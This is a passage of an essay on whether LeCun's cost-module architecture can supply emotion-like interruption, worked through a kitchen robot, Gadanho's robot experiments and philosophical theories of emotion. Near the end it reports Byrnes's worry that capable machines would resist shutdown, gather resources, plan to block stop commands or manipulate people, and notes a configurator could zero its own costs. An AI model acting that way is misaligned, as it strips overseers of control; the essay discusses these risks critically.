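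Early in his paper, LeCun mentions another way for animals to notice danger. When they perceive something that doesn't fit their world model, they can dismiss it as a misreading or pay it special attention because it may be dangerous. The experiments with broken patterns of tones point to the same sort of process. This process depends on a failed prediction rather than a rating, so in a machine, the ability would come mainly from the world model.

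A planner that starts again after every action is polling, or checking at intervals instead of waiting for a signal. Simon would accept this as a form of *interrupting*, since he allowed the noticing process to share a processor with the task as long as it checks often enough. The problem is the length of each interval. The robot observes the kitchen once at the start of a planning cycle, then may revise its plan many times, and it bases every rating in that cycle on the first observation. If the pan catches fire just after the robot looks, no plan will take the fire into account until the next cycle.

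Suppose each cycle of planning and acting takes 20 seconds, dealing with the pan takes 30, and the curtains will catch in 45. In Simon's terms, c + r is 50 and d is 45, so the robot may be up to 5 seconds too late even though it rates the fire perfectly. A 2-second cycle would leave at least 13 seconds to spare. Whether replanning can replace an interrupt therefore depends partly on engineering, such as the speed of the computer. The language model that played a video game only by planning failed for this reason when the game moved on too quickly.

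In Mode-1 the robot acts without planning, so a jump in the cost doesn't change its next step, and faster planning doesn't help. The robot would turn back if it made a plan, but the high cost doesn't by itself make it start planning.

A number that rates plans can redirect an agent's gaze, but not necessarily its other processes. When a robot chooses to turn back, its camera also turns towards the stove. But choosing that plan doesn't by itself make the robot search its memory for the lid or accept weaker evidence that the curtains are smouldering, as Cosmides and Tooby's fear program would.

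A total cost of 17 doesn't by itself show whether the trouble is a fire or a wet floor. But because the modules in LeCun's design are differentiable, the machine can calculate which features of the state are raising the cost. If a small fall in the pan's temperature would lower the cost a lot, and moving the bowl would barely affect it, the robot should evidently attend to the pan. LeCun mentions planning, reasoning and learning as uses for this calculation. Using it to direct attention from moment to moment would take another mechanism to read the result and adjust perception, but that mechanism would have good information to work with.

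### Why the new priority may not last

The weakest point is keeping the new priority in place. The robot rates its plans afresh each time, so the stove stays first only while it rates highest. If an open cupboard door hides the pan, the fire could drop out of the robot's state, and the robot would head for the table again.

LeCun's design offers an answer to this version of the problem, because its world model is supposed to fill in what perception can't currently supply and its short-term memory keeps recent states. A robot built this way could go on representing the fire behind the door, and its cost module would go on rating it. The fire would stay a priority because the robot still represented the pan as burning, which is often the best reason for a priority to persist.

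Wavering estimates cause more trouble. Suppose the fire is smaller and the robot can't tell exactly how bad it is. If it estimates the fire costs at half of those in the table, going on costs 10 and turning back costs 10.5, so it goes on. If it estimates them at six-tenths, going on costs 11.4 and turning back 10.8, so it turns back. If its estimate drifted between the two, the robot might turn round every few steps and neither serve the soup nor cover the pan. The interruption theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes correct values and free switching.

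A simple remedy is to have the robot abandon its current plan only for one whose cost is at least 2 lower. Small changes in its estimate then wouldn't turn it round, but the original fire, with a difference of 5, still would. This rule depends on which plan the robot is already following, which isn't part of a rating of the kitchen. A designer could make it part of the rating by including the current plan in the state and adding a cost for changing it. LeCun's list of possible drives includes a low cost when the agent is fulfilling a particular program. Such a drive would favour persistence in general, though, so it would make the robot slower to leave the soup as well as the fire. Frijda's control precedence is more selective, because it protects the emotional impulse against other activities without protecting those activities against the impulse.

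### One engine and several needs

Simon's argument was about people, so it doesn't automatically apply to a machine, but LeCun's design meets Simon's premises fairly well. The design has one world-model engine and several drives. LeCun expects the world to be only partly predictable, especially when other intelligent agents are around, and a robot that can burn or run out of power has deadlines.

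The agent therefore needs something that checks for urgent matters while the engine is busy, and some way to set the engine's current job aside. This need arises when one job, such as planning a whole dinner, occupies the engine for longer than the agent can safely ignore everything else. Having only one engine is not enough to create the need, because an engine that could finish a new plan in a tenth of a second would return to the kitchen often enough to deal with most household emergencies.

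The cost module could supply half of what is missing. The perception and cost modules are separate from the engine, so they can rate the *current* state while the engine is working on something else. The intrinsic cost alone would give a warning only once things were already bad, but the critic can also take the current state as its input. If it has learned that burning pans lead to high costs, it can predict trouble in a single pass, without simulating anything. In the soup example, the critic's output might rise from 0 to 14 while the engine was still comparing routes to the table.

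A high output from LeCun's critic would be close to Hyvärinen's "threat", a prediction that things may turn out much worse than expected. To turn it into an interrupt, a designer would need to add a rule such as "stop planning if the critic's output rises above 5" and a connection that stops the engine. In LeCun's planning loop, a high output doesn't stop anything. His critic can therefore do the fast, low-compute part of the work that Sloman gives to an alarm, but the loop doesn't act urgently on the result.

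### A robot that needed reasons to reconsider

Some of the best evidence on whether rating and interrupting are separate functions comes from a simulated robot. In *Robot Learning Driven by Emotions* (2001), Gadanho and Hallam gave the robot an emotion system that supplied the reward it learned from, influenced what it perceived, and determined when it should reconsider what it was doing. A companion paper, *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control* (1999), compared using emotions to trigger this reconsideration with more traditional ways of detecting important events, and found that the emotional trigger made learning more efficient.

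The robot had to keep its battery charged, avoid collisions and keep moving in a small maze with two energy sources. It could choose among three ready-made behaviours: avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls. To charge, it had to bump into a source to release energy, then quickly turn around, because the sensors that absorbed the energy were at its rear. Each source ran out after a few charges and recovered slowly, so the robot had to travel between them.

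In *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*, Gadanho (2003) tested this controller again on a slightly harder version of the task, in 100 trials of three million steps each. By the end of the trials, when learning had settled, the robot's average energy level was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that picked behaviours at random averaged 0.02. The emotional robot spent 2.14% of the time in collision, and the random one 3.74%.

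She then replaced the emotion model with what she called a goal system, which did the same two jobs of rewarding the robot and prompting it to reconsider. It calculated the robot's well-being roughly as

well-being = 0.6 × current state + recent changes + 0.2 × predicted changes

where each goal had its own weight: 1.0 for energy, 0.6 for avoiding collisions and 0.4 for moving. Changes and predicted changes also had a second use. When one occurred, the robot stopped to choose a behaviour again, and at all other times it kept doing what it was already doing. This version reached an energy level of 0.61.

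Because each kind of event had two uses, Gadanho could remove one and leave the other in place:

| Type of event | Energy if it no longer affects the reward | Energy if it no longer prompts reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| A change in how well a goal is being met | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| A prediction of such a change | 0.62 | 0.00 |

Leaving predictions out of the robot's reward barely changed its final performance, but when they no longer prompted it to reconsider what it was doing, it failed completely. When only the energy predictions stopped prompting it, it travelled around the maze without hitting anything but never managed to charge, because nothing made it reconsider at the moment a source released energy. Without the prompts about low activity, the robot eventually stood still, and since nothing around it changed any more, nothing prompted it to move.

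The ratings mattered too. The robot averaged only 0.03 when its reward left out energy. It therefore needed both a rating of its situation and a signal for when to act on what it had learned.

Gadanho also tried a robot that reconsidered at fixed intervals, like a planner that starts again every few steps. It averaged 0.09, against 0.63 and 0.69 for two versions of the same design that reconsidered when something happened. This is weaker evidence against replanning on a schedule than it seems, because the robot learned only when it reconsidered, so the schedule also changed what it learned from. Most of its learning now came from steps when nothing had happened, and Gadanho blames these steps for its failure. A planner with a good world model wouldn't have to learn this way, and might do much better on the same schedule.

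The detector that prompted the robot used a simple rule to filter out small fluctuations in its sensor readings. It counted a change in light only if the new reading differed from the recent average by more than 0.02 and by more than 2.5 standard deviations. For example, if recent readings averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the light had to go above 0.55 or below 0.45. Detecting a change this way involved almost no evaluation. The goal system determined whether the change was good or bad only afterwards, when it worked out what the change meant for the robot's energy.

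The goal system also shows that a rating can help to hold a priority if the rating depends on the past. Once the battery fell below 0.6, the robot counted as needing to recover until the charge was back up to 0.9. Suppose the charge is 0.7 and the robot's other goals are met. Its current state is rated 1, the best possible, if the charge hasn't yet dropped below 0.6, but about −0.2 if the robot still needs to recover and the charge isn't rising. LeCun's intrinsic cost could do the same if the state it rated included a record of whether the robot needed to recover.

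The robot was simulated, a person had designed its behaviours, and it would be a stretch to say it was afraid of running out of power. Gadanho says that the goal system doesn't model emotions explicitly, but it did at least as well as the emotion model it replaced. This suggests that the two jobs mattered more than whether the system doing them counted as an emotion.

### Motives that don't come from a reward

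Everything so far assumes that an agent turns to the fire because it rates some outcome as bad. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, Sloman (2009) denied that motives have to work this way. He agreed that some motives aim to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, as many researchers assume all motives do, but argued that others can come from mechanisms that simply produce a new motive when certain conditions occur, much as a reflex produces a movement.

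Evolution could favour such a mechanism because the resulting actions helped the animal's ancestors, for example by giving them knowledge that later proved useful. The animal need not expect any benefit, or even represent one. A child who sees a box with a lid may want to open it without predicting that this will be pleasant or useful.

We can describe almost any consistent behaviour as lowering a cost, so it doesn't settle much if a defender of costs says the child is lowering the cost of leaving the box shut. Sloman's point is about what happens inside the agent. If the motive appears first and no earlier rating produced it, a cost added afterwards describes the motive but doesn't explain where it came from.

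An agent can change its priorities in an emergency without evaluating the emergency. Meta's robot arm works towards any picture that the researchers supply, without rating whether the goal is worth having. Suppose a designer gave the soup robot a rule that replaced its goal with a picture of a covered pan whenever it saw flames. The robot would turn back and look for the lid. It would still use a cost to measure its distance from the new picture, but it would have no cost for fire, heat or damage.

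The same robot would be easy to mislead. It would leave the soup for a candle on a birthday cake, and if it saw flames and a falling child at once, the rule would give it no reason to put the child first. An agent with many such rules needs a way to choose between the conflicting motives they produce, and the obvious way is to rate what is at stake. Sloman's own architecture uses a crude rating of this kind, the motive's insistence.

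## Could a configurator supply what the cost module lacks?

Some part of the robot has to contain the rule that makes it drop its soup and look for a lid when a fire starts. In LeCun's design, the obvious place is the configurator, because it sets the agent's subgoals and can adjust the modules that would have to respond to the fire.

### What LeCun says about it

LeCun calls the configurator the agent's main controller. It receives input from every other module and adjusts their parameters and internal connections. It can route signals, switch on parts of a network and focus attention.

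LeCun also suggests how to build some of this. A *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most language models, takes a list of items called tokens and computes how they relate to one another. If the world model is a transformer, the configurator can add extra tokens to the list, which changes how the network processes the rest. It could also adjust the early layers of the vision network to detect simple visual patterns faster. LeCun compares this to how people can prime themselves to find one item in a cluttered drawer, or fruit in a forest.

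He thinks the configurator's most important function may be to set subgoals and make the cost match them. A subgoal can be a relation between objects, such as a nut being on a screw. The critic would then measure how far the world is from that relation. For a robot in a burning kitchen, the relation might be a lid being on a pan.

LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" of the poorly understood parts of his proposal. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals, but he doesn't specify how it would do this or how it could learn to. His reasons for including one, saving hardware and sharing knowledge between tasks, have nothing to do with urgency. Simon also started from a processor that can do little at once, but he concluded that it must be interruptible, while LeCun concludes only that the agent has to do one task at a time.

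### The configurator and the five roles

*Noticing.* The configurator receives input from the cost module, so a sudden rise in the cost of the current state could reach it. But LeCun also has it prime perception for the current task, which can make the system miss the stove. He doesn't reserve any part of perception for other matters. The design would let the configurator prime perception for soup and flames together, but then something has to specify that flames are always worth looking for.

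LeCun also suggests that the configurator may need to monitor the agent itself, an ability that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his collaborators treat as one type of consciousness. This ability resembles Sloman's meta-management. It might let a robot notice that it has spent too long comparing routes to the table, but it wouldn't reveal a fire that perception had left out.

The configurator can change connections, so it could presumably interrupt the world-model engine halfway through a plan. It could also stop a habit, because in LeCun's design it adjusts the policy that acts in Mode-1. LeCun doesn't say when it would do either. He describes it as preparing the other modules for a task, but leaves it unclear whether it keeps working during the task. If it works only between tasks, the robot will finish with the soup first, like the robot that kept scrubbing plates until 12:30.

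LeCun is most explicit about the configurator's role in changing priorities. The configurator sets the weights in the cost and chooses subgoals, so it can give the stove priority over the soup. It can also do the opposite, as the next example shows.

*Redirecting attention and other processes.* Here the configurator could do much that a rating can't. It could make perception accept weaker evidence of smoke, have the world model simulate flames instead of sloshing soup, and prepare the policy to grasp a lid. LeCun also allows it to influence which of several uncertain outcomes the world model considers, so a robot near a fire could simulate more of the bad ones. Many of the changes in Cosmides and Tooby's fear program have a counterpart here. But LeCun describes a set of adjustable settings, and fear would be one particular combination of them. Either the agent has to store that combination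 in advance or the configurator has to work it out during the fire.

*Holding the new priority.* LeCun doesn't discuss how long a configuration lasts. If the configurator treated the fire as an ordinary task, the robot might well stick with it until the pan was covered. But it would stick with the soup just as firmly, which would make it harder to switch to the fire.

The largest gap is therefore in what triggers reconfiguration. In LeCun's account, the configurator serves the agent's task, whereas an emotion can make the agent abandon that task.

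### A robot that cares too much about soup

Suppose someone tells the robot that the soup matters a great deal, and the configurator raises the weight of the task cost from 1 to 3. Then the pan catches fire, in full view. The task costs were 3 for going on and 9 for turning back, and the fire costs were 14 and 3. The table shows the totals for several weights on the task:

| Weight on the soup | Go on to the table | Turn back to the stove | Choice |
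|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 14 = 17 | 9 + 3 = 12 | Turn back |
| 1.5 | 4.5 + 14 = 18.5 | 13.5 + 3 = 16.5 | Turn back |
| 2 | 6 + 14 = 20 | 18 + 3 = 21 | Go on |
| 3 | 9 + 14 = 23 | 27 + 3 = 30 | Go on |

If the weight is w, the totals are equal when

3w + 14 = 9w + 3, so w = 11/6, or about 1.83

Above that weight, the robot ignores a fire even though it has seen it, rated it and has a plan for it. No module has failed, because the configurator has made the robot concentrate on its task, which is what LeCun wants the configurator to do.

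A permanent ceiling on the weight wouldn't solve this, because the limit depends on the fire. The limit is 1.83 when the fire makes continuing worse than turning back by 11, but it would be about 0.83 if a smaller fire made continuing worse by 5. The configurator has to lower the weight when there is a reason to, so it needs a signal that there is one.

The cost itself might do so. When the fire starts, the total for going on jumps from 9 to 23, and the configurator could receive that number. But a jammed door could raise the total just as much, so to tell the two apart, the configurator would need to know which of the smaller costs had risen. LeCun doesn't say whether the configurator receives those costs separately.

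Perhaps the configurator could learn when to lower the weight, but training it to reduce the total cost would be a mistake, because it could do that just by lowering the weight. The best available total is 23 with a weight of 3, 12 with a weight of 1, and 3 with a weight of 0. If the configurator could also set the weight on the fire to 0, the total would be 0 and the kitchen would burn down. LeCun made the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent this collapse.

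A safer training signal would be the intrinsic cost with *fixed* weights, added up over the minutes or hours after each choice of configuration. On this measure, walking away from the fire has a total cost of 14 over three steps and turning back has a total cost of 3, whatever weight the configurator gave to the soup. The configurator could learn from this to lower the soup's weight when flames are in view. It would need some fires in its training, real or simulated, and a drive to carry out instructions, without which it would learn to give soup no weight.

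### A controller with built-in rules

The configurator might not have to learn this. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) proposed a controller called System M, whose main switching rules would be in place from the start.

They divide the rest of the agent's learning between System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. System M decides which of these runs, whether it learns or only makes predictions and choices, and whether its input comes from the senses or from memory. It doesn't process camera images or movements itself. It reads a small number of summary signals and opens or closes connections between the other parts. Written as a policy, it is

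π(aᵐ | sᵐ)

where sᵐ is the agent's internal state, as those signals describe it, and aᵐ is an action on the agent's own parts, such as disconnecting the senses during sleep.

The signals are of three kinds. Some concern the agent's own knowledge, such as uncertainty or a failed prediction. Others come from inborn detectors for things like heights or an object that looms closer. The rest come from the body, such as pain or low energy. Dupoux and colleagues list the effects that researchers have found such signals to have in people and animals, including these:

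| Signal | Effects |
|---|---|
| Pain | Plans stop and reactive behaviour takes over; the animal replays the event later and can learn from a single case |
| A possible threat, such as a looming or snake-like object | The animal attends to it, learns faster, and freezes or becomes very vigilant |
| Hunger | The animal explores more and detects food better |
| An unexpected outcome | The animal attends to it and starts to explore |
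| High stress | The animal relies on reactive behaviour and on what it already knows |

In 2022 LeCun treated pain as a high intrinsic cost, which can influence an action only through planning or training, but in the 2026 table pain "interrupts all goal-directed plans". High stress also moves an animal from something like Mode-2 to something like Mode-1. LeCun's earlier description of the two modes has no rule for choosing between them.

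In principle, System M would therefore supply the missing trigger. Dupoux and colleagues designed it to manage learning, however, and call it a blueprint that needs much more work. They offer the table as inspiration for artificial controllers, not as a theory of emotion. They mention LeCun's configurator as an earlier way to specify tasks flexibly, but don't say that System M is the same module. The table also leaves out details such as how long vigilance lasts after a threat, or which signal takes priority when an animal is both in pain and starving.

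Built-in rules conflict less than they seem to with LeCun's view that behaviour programmed for particular conditions is brittle, because System M's rules would select a way of operating and leave the movements to other parts. The rule "if in pain, stop planning and react" will work in more kitchens than "if in pain, step to the left". But a designer or a training process still has to determine in advance which signals should be able to change how the system operates.

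Dupoux and colleagues would leave that to a process modelled on evolution. A computer would simulate the whole lives of many agents, each with a System M that stays fixed for life, and would favour the versions whose agents scored best on a measure designed by people. Versions that ignored fires would presumably die out, as long as the simulated world contained fires. But each life would count as only one data point, so the process could need millions of lives.

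### Working parts of a configurator

Researchers have built some pieces of what LeCun described. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a short description of the task to adjust perception. They tested three simulated tasks, in which an agent crossed two rooms, pushed a T-shaped block or moved a cube with a robot arm. They added up to eight moving look-alikes to each scene and specified in a sentence which object mattered. They trained the vision module to turn the cluttered scene into the representation of the same scene without the clutter.

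With eight look-alikes present, the planner kept 83.8% of its success rate from uncluttered scenes, compared with 42.0% for planners whose perception didn't depend on the task. When Shen and colleagues gave the planner a sentence that named the wrong object, with everything else unchanged, its average success rate fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, barely above the 29.1% that random actions achieved.

So the configuration of perception can decide whether a planner succeeds, but it may also keep the system from noticing things outside its task. The system had no way to detect that the sentence was wrong, and its training rewarded it for leaving out whatever the sentence didn't call for. In another test, the researchers used an image-editing program to add plausible but irrelevant objects to pictures of real scenes. The added objects became harder to detect in the resulting representations, while the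 parts of the scene that mattered to the task stayed about as easy to detect. None of the added objects was dangerous, but a burning pan is also irrelevant to carrying soup, so the system might filter it out too.

LeCun left open how to choose subgoals and when to change them. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) made some progress on this in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They first trained a network to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured places in a certain order, either on a grid or in a simulation of a four-legged robot. The network was not given the place an agent was heading for, but the researchers could read this from the network's internal activity.

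They then added a second network, the *metacontroller*, which steers the first by altering that activity. At each step, a switching unit determines whether to keep the current alteration or replace it. The metacontroller learned to keep each alteration for the many steps the agent needed to reach one of the places. By trying whole subgoals instead of single movements, the agent could learn longer tasks that rewarded it only at the end, including some where ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

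This metacontroller holds a priority and releases it, whereas LeCun states no rule by which his cost module or configurator would do so. But during training it had access to each recorded sequence from beginning to end, and the agents in the recordings were working through a list with no emergencies to interrupt them. The recordings therefore contained no examples of dropping a subgoal for something more urgent. Recordings that included emergencies might teach the metacontroller to do this, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not test that.

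The first work on System M itself concerns learning. *TFGN* (2026) describes its method for large language models as the first realisation of the framework at that scale. System M, as the paper describes it, controls which updates the network makes during training, so it wouldn't stop a robot carrying soup.

### The smallest addition that would work

LeCun's design would need four additions to meet the requirements of Simon, Sloman and Frijda:

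1. *A protected watch.* Part of perception, which the configurator can't adjust, sends a rough picture of the surroundings to the cost module at short intervals. The cost module rates this picture with fixed weights, even while the world-model engine is busy.
2. *A threshold.* If the rating goes above a certain level, a signal stops the current plan or habit, and the memory stores the unfinished task. The level is higher when the current task is more important.
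3. *Prepared configurations.* The signal identifies which of the smaller costs has risen, and the configurator loads a matching setting for perception, the world model, the cost and the policy.
4. *A latch.* The new setting stays in force until the rating has dropped well below the level that triggered it.

Simon's two requirements can be met with only the watch and a threshold. Sloman's attention filter is the reason to let the threshold vary. If we let a designer's purpose stand in for a biological function, the robot would already fit Sloman's general definition of an emotional state when the signal stopped its plan. Frijda's theory requires the prepared configurations, which make the robot ready for a certain kind of action, and the latch, which gives that readiness control precedence.

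With these additions, the kitchen robot would respond to the fire by replanning. It is carrying soup with a task weight of 3 and an alarm threshold of 5. When the pan catches fire, the watch's rating rises from 0 to 14 and the signal stops the robot. The configurator lowers the weight on the soup to 1, primes perception for flames and lids, and sets up the world model to predict how fire spreads. In the new plan, turning back now costs 12 and going on costs 17, so the robot turns back.

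When the lid is halfway over the pan, the rating drops to 4. With only the threshold, the alarm would end there, the weight would return to 3, and the robot might pick up the soup again while the pan was still burning. If the latch releases only when the rating drops below 1, the robot finishes covering the pan. Meanwhile the threshold has risen to 20, so a ringing telephone, rated 6, doesn't interrupt, but a child reaching for the hot handle, rated 40, does.

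Most of these additions reuse modules already in LeCun's design. The new parts are a share of perception that doesn't serve the task, a few stored settings, and a connection that lets a rating stop the planner. The design has room for such a connection because the configurator already receives input from the cost module, though LeCun's diagram omits the configurator's inputs for clarity.

### False alarms and lost work

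An agent that keeps watch for fires loses time to false alarms every day, while real fires are rare. If the robot works eight hours a day and checks its surroundings every 2 seconds, it makes 14,400 checks a day. If one harmless check in 1,000 sets off the alarm, it would have about 14 false alarms a day. At 3 minutes each to put down the soup and fetch the lid, these would take about 43 minutes. With one real fire every few years, almost every alarm would be false.

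Raising the threshold so that only one harmless check in 100,000 triggered an alarm would cut false alarms to about one a week. But the robot would then miss more fires while they were small and easiest to put out.

A better remedy is to interrupt in two stages. The first signal makes the robot stop and look for 2 seconds, which takes about half a minute a day. The robot fully changes its configuration only if it confirms the danger when it looks. If it wrongly confirms one false alarm in 20, it loses about another 2 minutes a day, so the total is under 3 minutes instead of 43. The drawbacks are a 2-second delay in a real fire and whatever damage follows when the robot looks but misses a fire.

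The order of the stages matters. If the robot began to accept weaker evidence of danger, as in Cosmides and Tooby's fear program, before it took the second look, it would be more likely to mistake an orange towel for a flame a second time.

The latch also means that a false alarm does more harm once the robot has accepted it as real, because the latch keeps the robot from leaving a harmless pan just as it keeps it from leaving a burning one too early. A latch on fires should therefore have a quick test for release, such as whether the pan is hot. A kitchen robot with a heat sensor can easily run that test, but a quick test is harder to find for fears that no sensor can settle, such as whether a guest has taken offence.

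### Who may turn down a drive?

An agent with something like fear would sometimes have to turn down its other drives, although LeCun warns against complicated changes to them. For example, a robot fighting a fire should ignore a battery at 15%.

Restricting how much the configurator can change the drives' weights would give less protection than LeCun's warning suggests, because only the ratio between weights affects the choice of plan. Tripling the soup robot's weight on soup has the same effect on its choice as cutting its weight on fire to a third, even though the intrinsic cost stays the same. The configurator can also make a drive ineffective by setting perception to leave out what the drive responds to. Byrnes has raised the related question of how the intrinsic cost, which never changes, could keep correctly reading representations that change as the machine learns.

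The protected watch would address much of this concern. The configurator could turn a drive down in planning but not in the watch, so during the fire the robot would ignore its battery at 15% but still get an alarm at 3%. For the same reason, the watch needs representations that stay fixed, or someone has to check regularly that the cost module can still detect a fire from them.

Byrnes's main criticism, however, suggests that the watch itself is risky. He argues that drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity would work against human control, because a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gain resources. He also argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a machine care about people. A machine with a drive to win praise, for instance, might satisfy it by drugging people into praising it.

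If he is right, making the intrinsic cost immutable would preserve its mistakes, and adding an alarm would give those mistakes more influence over behavior. A person's instruction can outweigh hunger when hunger is only one term in a total, but if hunger can stop any task and keep priority until the battery is full, the instruction has to exceed the threshold for interrupting it. The database program ACRES already made its user enter the shutdown command twice.

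A designer could let a person's stop command get through every threshold and release every latch. This is probably enough for a soup robot. It wouldn't answer Byrnes's worry that more capable machines would plan ahead to prevent anyone from giving the command. That problem comes from the drives and the planner, and it would exist without any interrupts.

Dupoux and colleagues also expect a conflict between adaptability and control, and suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it. A short table of rules would make that easier, since an auditor could look up what pain does. If System M were a neural network produced by a process like evolution, there might be no such table.

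### Where the emotion would be

LeCun traces machine emotions to the two parts of the cost module. A defender of LeCun could accept all four additions and say that the cost module still produces the emotion, because what a module produces can lie outside it. Removing one part at a time makes it easier to judge whether the emotion is *in* the cost module.

Without the signal to the configurator, the watch still rates the burning pan at 14, but the weight on the soup stays at 3 and the robot keeps walking. Someone who thinks an emotion is an evaluation might still call this fear, though a very calm one. A control theorist would say the robot has registered a danger but has no emotion about it.

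Suppose the robot has the configurator but not the rating, and a person running a fire drill tells it to cover a pan that isn't burning. The configurator lowers the weight on the soup and primes perception for flames and lids, as it would in a fire, so the robot may look the same from outside. But if the person says "never mind, bring the soup", it brings the soup, because the configuration depended only on the instruction. This robot resembles Scarantino's trained soldier, who does what is needed to deal with the tiger without being in the grip of an emotion. The same settings can therefore occur with or without an emotion.

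The two robots differ in what put the configuration in place and what keeps it there. In the real fire, a detected danger does both, and an ordinary instruction can't cancel the configuration. If the robot has anything like fear, the best place to look for it is in the detector's control over the configurator. Sloman similarly thought that perturbance arose from several mechanisms working together.

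Something other than LeCun's cost module could serve as the detector. Some of the inborn detectors that Dupoux and colleagues describe respond to a simple pattern, such as a shape that grows quickly in the visual field. Such a detector could make an animal freeze without first computing a number for how bad the situation is. A machine with only detectors of this kind could have something like Sloman's primary emotions without any intrinsic cost. But it couldn't dread tomorrow's fire, because dread requires imagining the fire and recognising it as bad.

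## Is interruption necessary or sufficient for emotion?

A detector's control over the rest of the system doesn't seem enough to make the robot afraid, because many office buildings have something similar and nobody would call their alarm systems frightened. When a smoke detector goes off, the alarm system sounds a siren, closes the fire doors, stops the ventilation and sends the lifts to the ground floor. It stays in this state until someone resets it. The people in the building may be afraid, and the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that a group can have a collective fear, which narrows its attention and speeds up its decisions. But the alarm system would do the same in an empty building, so its response doesn't depend on anyone being afraid.

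### Machines that interrupt without fear

A computer's operating system fits the control theories just as well. When the disk signals that data has arrived, the processor suspends the running program, saves its place, switches to a more privileged mode and runs a short routine to handle the data. It holds back less urgent signals until the routine ends, then returns to the program. In a small way, the computer has detected something outside its task, interrupted the task, changed its priorities, redirected its processing and maintained the new priority.

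A control theorist could either accept that such machines have emotions, much as Evans accepted that worms do, or require something more than interruption.

One possible further condition for emotion is that the interrupt must serve the agent's own needs. Frijda held that there is no emotion unless a concern is at stake. This condition would exclude the operating system, which has no use for the data it fetches, and the alarm system, which protects the people in the building. But a laptop with 3% of its battery left stops what it is doing, saves its memory and switches itself off, and it doesn't seem afraid either. We could say that the need for power is the user's, since the laptop will work again once someone charges it. That seems right, but it gives us no clear test for when a robot's needs are its own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) draws a related distinction between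 an emotional episode that belongs to an agent and one that merely occurs in a system.

Another candidate is *rich appraisal*. A smoke detector registers only whether there is too much smoke, while a person also judges, for example, whether he can cope. As Goldenberg and Gross point out, the same event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent, depending on such appraisals. Appraisal can therefore explain how emotions differ, which interruption can't. Tappolet raises the same problem for action tendencies. People avoid both what frightens them and what disgusts them, in each case to protect themselves, so to distinguish the two emotions we seem to need an evaluation of the thing as dangerous or as contaminated.

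Appraisal isn't enough, though. The collision-warning system in an airliner calculates how soon another aircraft will come too close and whether the pilot should climb or descend, but it doesn't feel fear. Requiring a rich appraisal would exclude startle, which Sloman counts as a primary emotion.

Sloman adds *meta-management*, the control of one's own thinking, which an alarm system lacks. It explains why grief and infatuation feel so different from answering the door, but only tertiary emotions need it, and a frightened rat may lack it too. Sloman can still say that the rat has a primary emotion, which needs little more than an alarm, but that is also the class of emotion the office building comes closest to having.

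A control theorist therefore does best to set different requirements for different emotions. Fear would require a need and some appraisal, and grief would also require meta-management. Requiring appraisal brings evaluation back into the theory. LeCun's cost module, with its drives and predictions, would supply part of what the office alarm lacks.

There is also reason not to rely too heavily on these examples, since people may deny that a computer is afraid simply because they assume it feels nothing. If so, the examples count against leaving feeling out of the definition, and adding more functions to the computer won't change their minds.

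### Emotions that interrupt nothing

Some emotions don't seem to interrupt anything. Suppose a woman is washing up, and the smell of the soap reminds her of her grandmother's kitchen. She feels nostalgic and a little sad, but goes on washing plates at the same speed. Later she sits on the sofa, contented, with no task to interrupt.

Tappolet gives further examples that are awkward for motivational theories. Regret and relief concern the past, which nobody can change. A reader can feel compassion for Tolstoy's heroine Anna Karenina although there is nobody to help, and if anything, the compassion makes the reader continue the novel.

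One reply is that an emotion can be a mode of the whole system, which can start and continue without an interruption. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, happiness keeps a plan going. The woman's nostalgia might likewise change which memories come to mind without interrupting what she is doing with her hands. The reply works, but it replaces interruption with reconfiguration as the requirement for emotion. It also makes emotions harder to distinguish from moods, because a mood, such as an evening's irritability, is also a mode.

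Sloman's definition deals differently with emotions that don't interrupt, because it allows an emotion to be a disposition to interrupt that something is holding back. This fits a lover absorbed in his work. It fits contentment less well, because it is hard to say what contentment would interrupt. Contentment may instead make other things less able to interrupt, in which case contented people should be harder to distract. But Goldenberg and Gross cite work suggesting that positive emotions broaden attention, which might make contented people easier to distract. In either case, contentment would affect how the mind works without interrupting it.

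The other main reply is that "emotion" covers several kinds of state, and that control theories explain only some of them. Simon allowed for this when he treated aesthetic emotion as an exception. Some philosophers go further and doubt that emotions form a single natural kind. Tappolet mentions *song*, an emotion that the Ifaluk people of Micronesia recognise. It seems related to anger, but one anthropologist describes it as moral admonition with no disposition to revenge.

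Tappolet thinks we should give up on a single theory of emotion only if finding one proves impossible, and recommends starting from clear cases such as fear, anger and disgust. That is sensible, but these cases favour control theories, since each tends to start suddenly and require a response. If theorists had started with nostalgia, gratitude and awe, interruption might never have seemed a good candidate for what emotions have in common.

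### If emotions are evaluations

Evaluative theories can easily explain the sadness of the woman at the sink. On the *judgmental* version, which goes back to the Stoics, her sadness is a judgement that she has lost something valuable, and she can make that judgement while washing plates.

These theories also explain why an emotion can be mistaken. If a man is afraid of a dog and learns that it is harmless, his fear ought to change, just as a belief ought to change when it doesn't fit the world. But if he wants soup and there is none, his desire isn't wrong, and he may change the world to fit it by making some. Tappolet argues that if emotions were only motivations, they would be like desires, and it would be unclear why the dog's harmlessness should count against the fear.

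The judgmental version has trouble explaining the frightened passenger who believes that flying is safe. It implies that he is making two contradictory judgements, but his fear doesn't seem as irrational as that. Some philosophers therefore say that a frightened person only entertains the thought of danger, or sees the situation as dangerous, without judging that it is. But the passenger's fear still seems irrational to some degree, and merely entertaining a thought one believes to be false is not irrational at all. Both versions also have trouble explaining emotions in animals and infants. Mice seem to feel fear, but it is doubtful that they have the concept of danger, which they would need even to entertain the thought of it.

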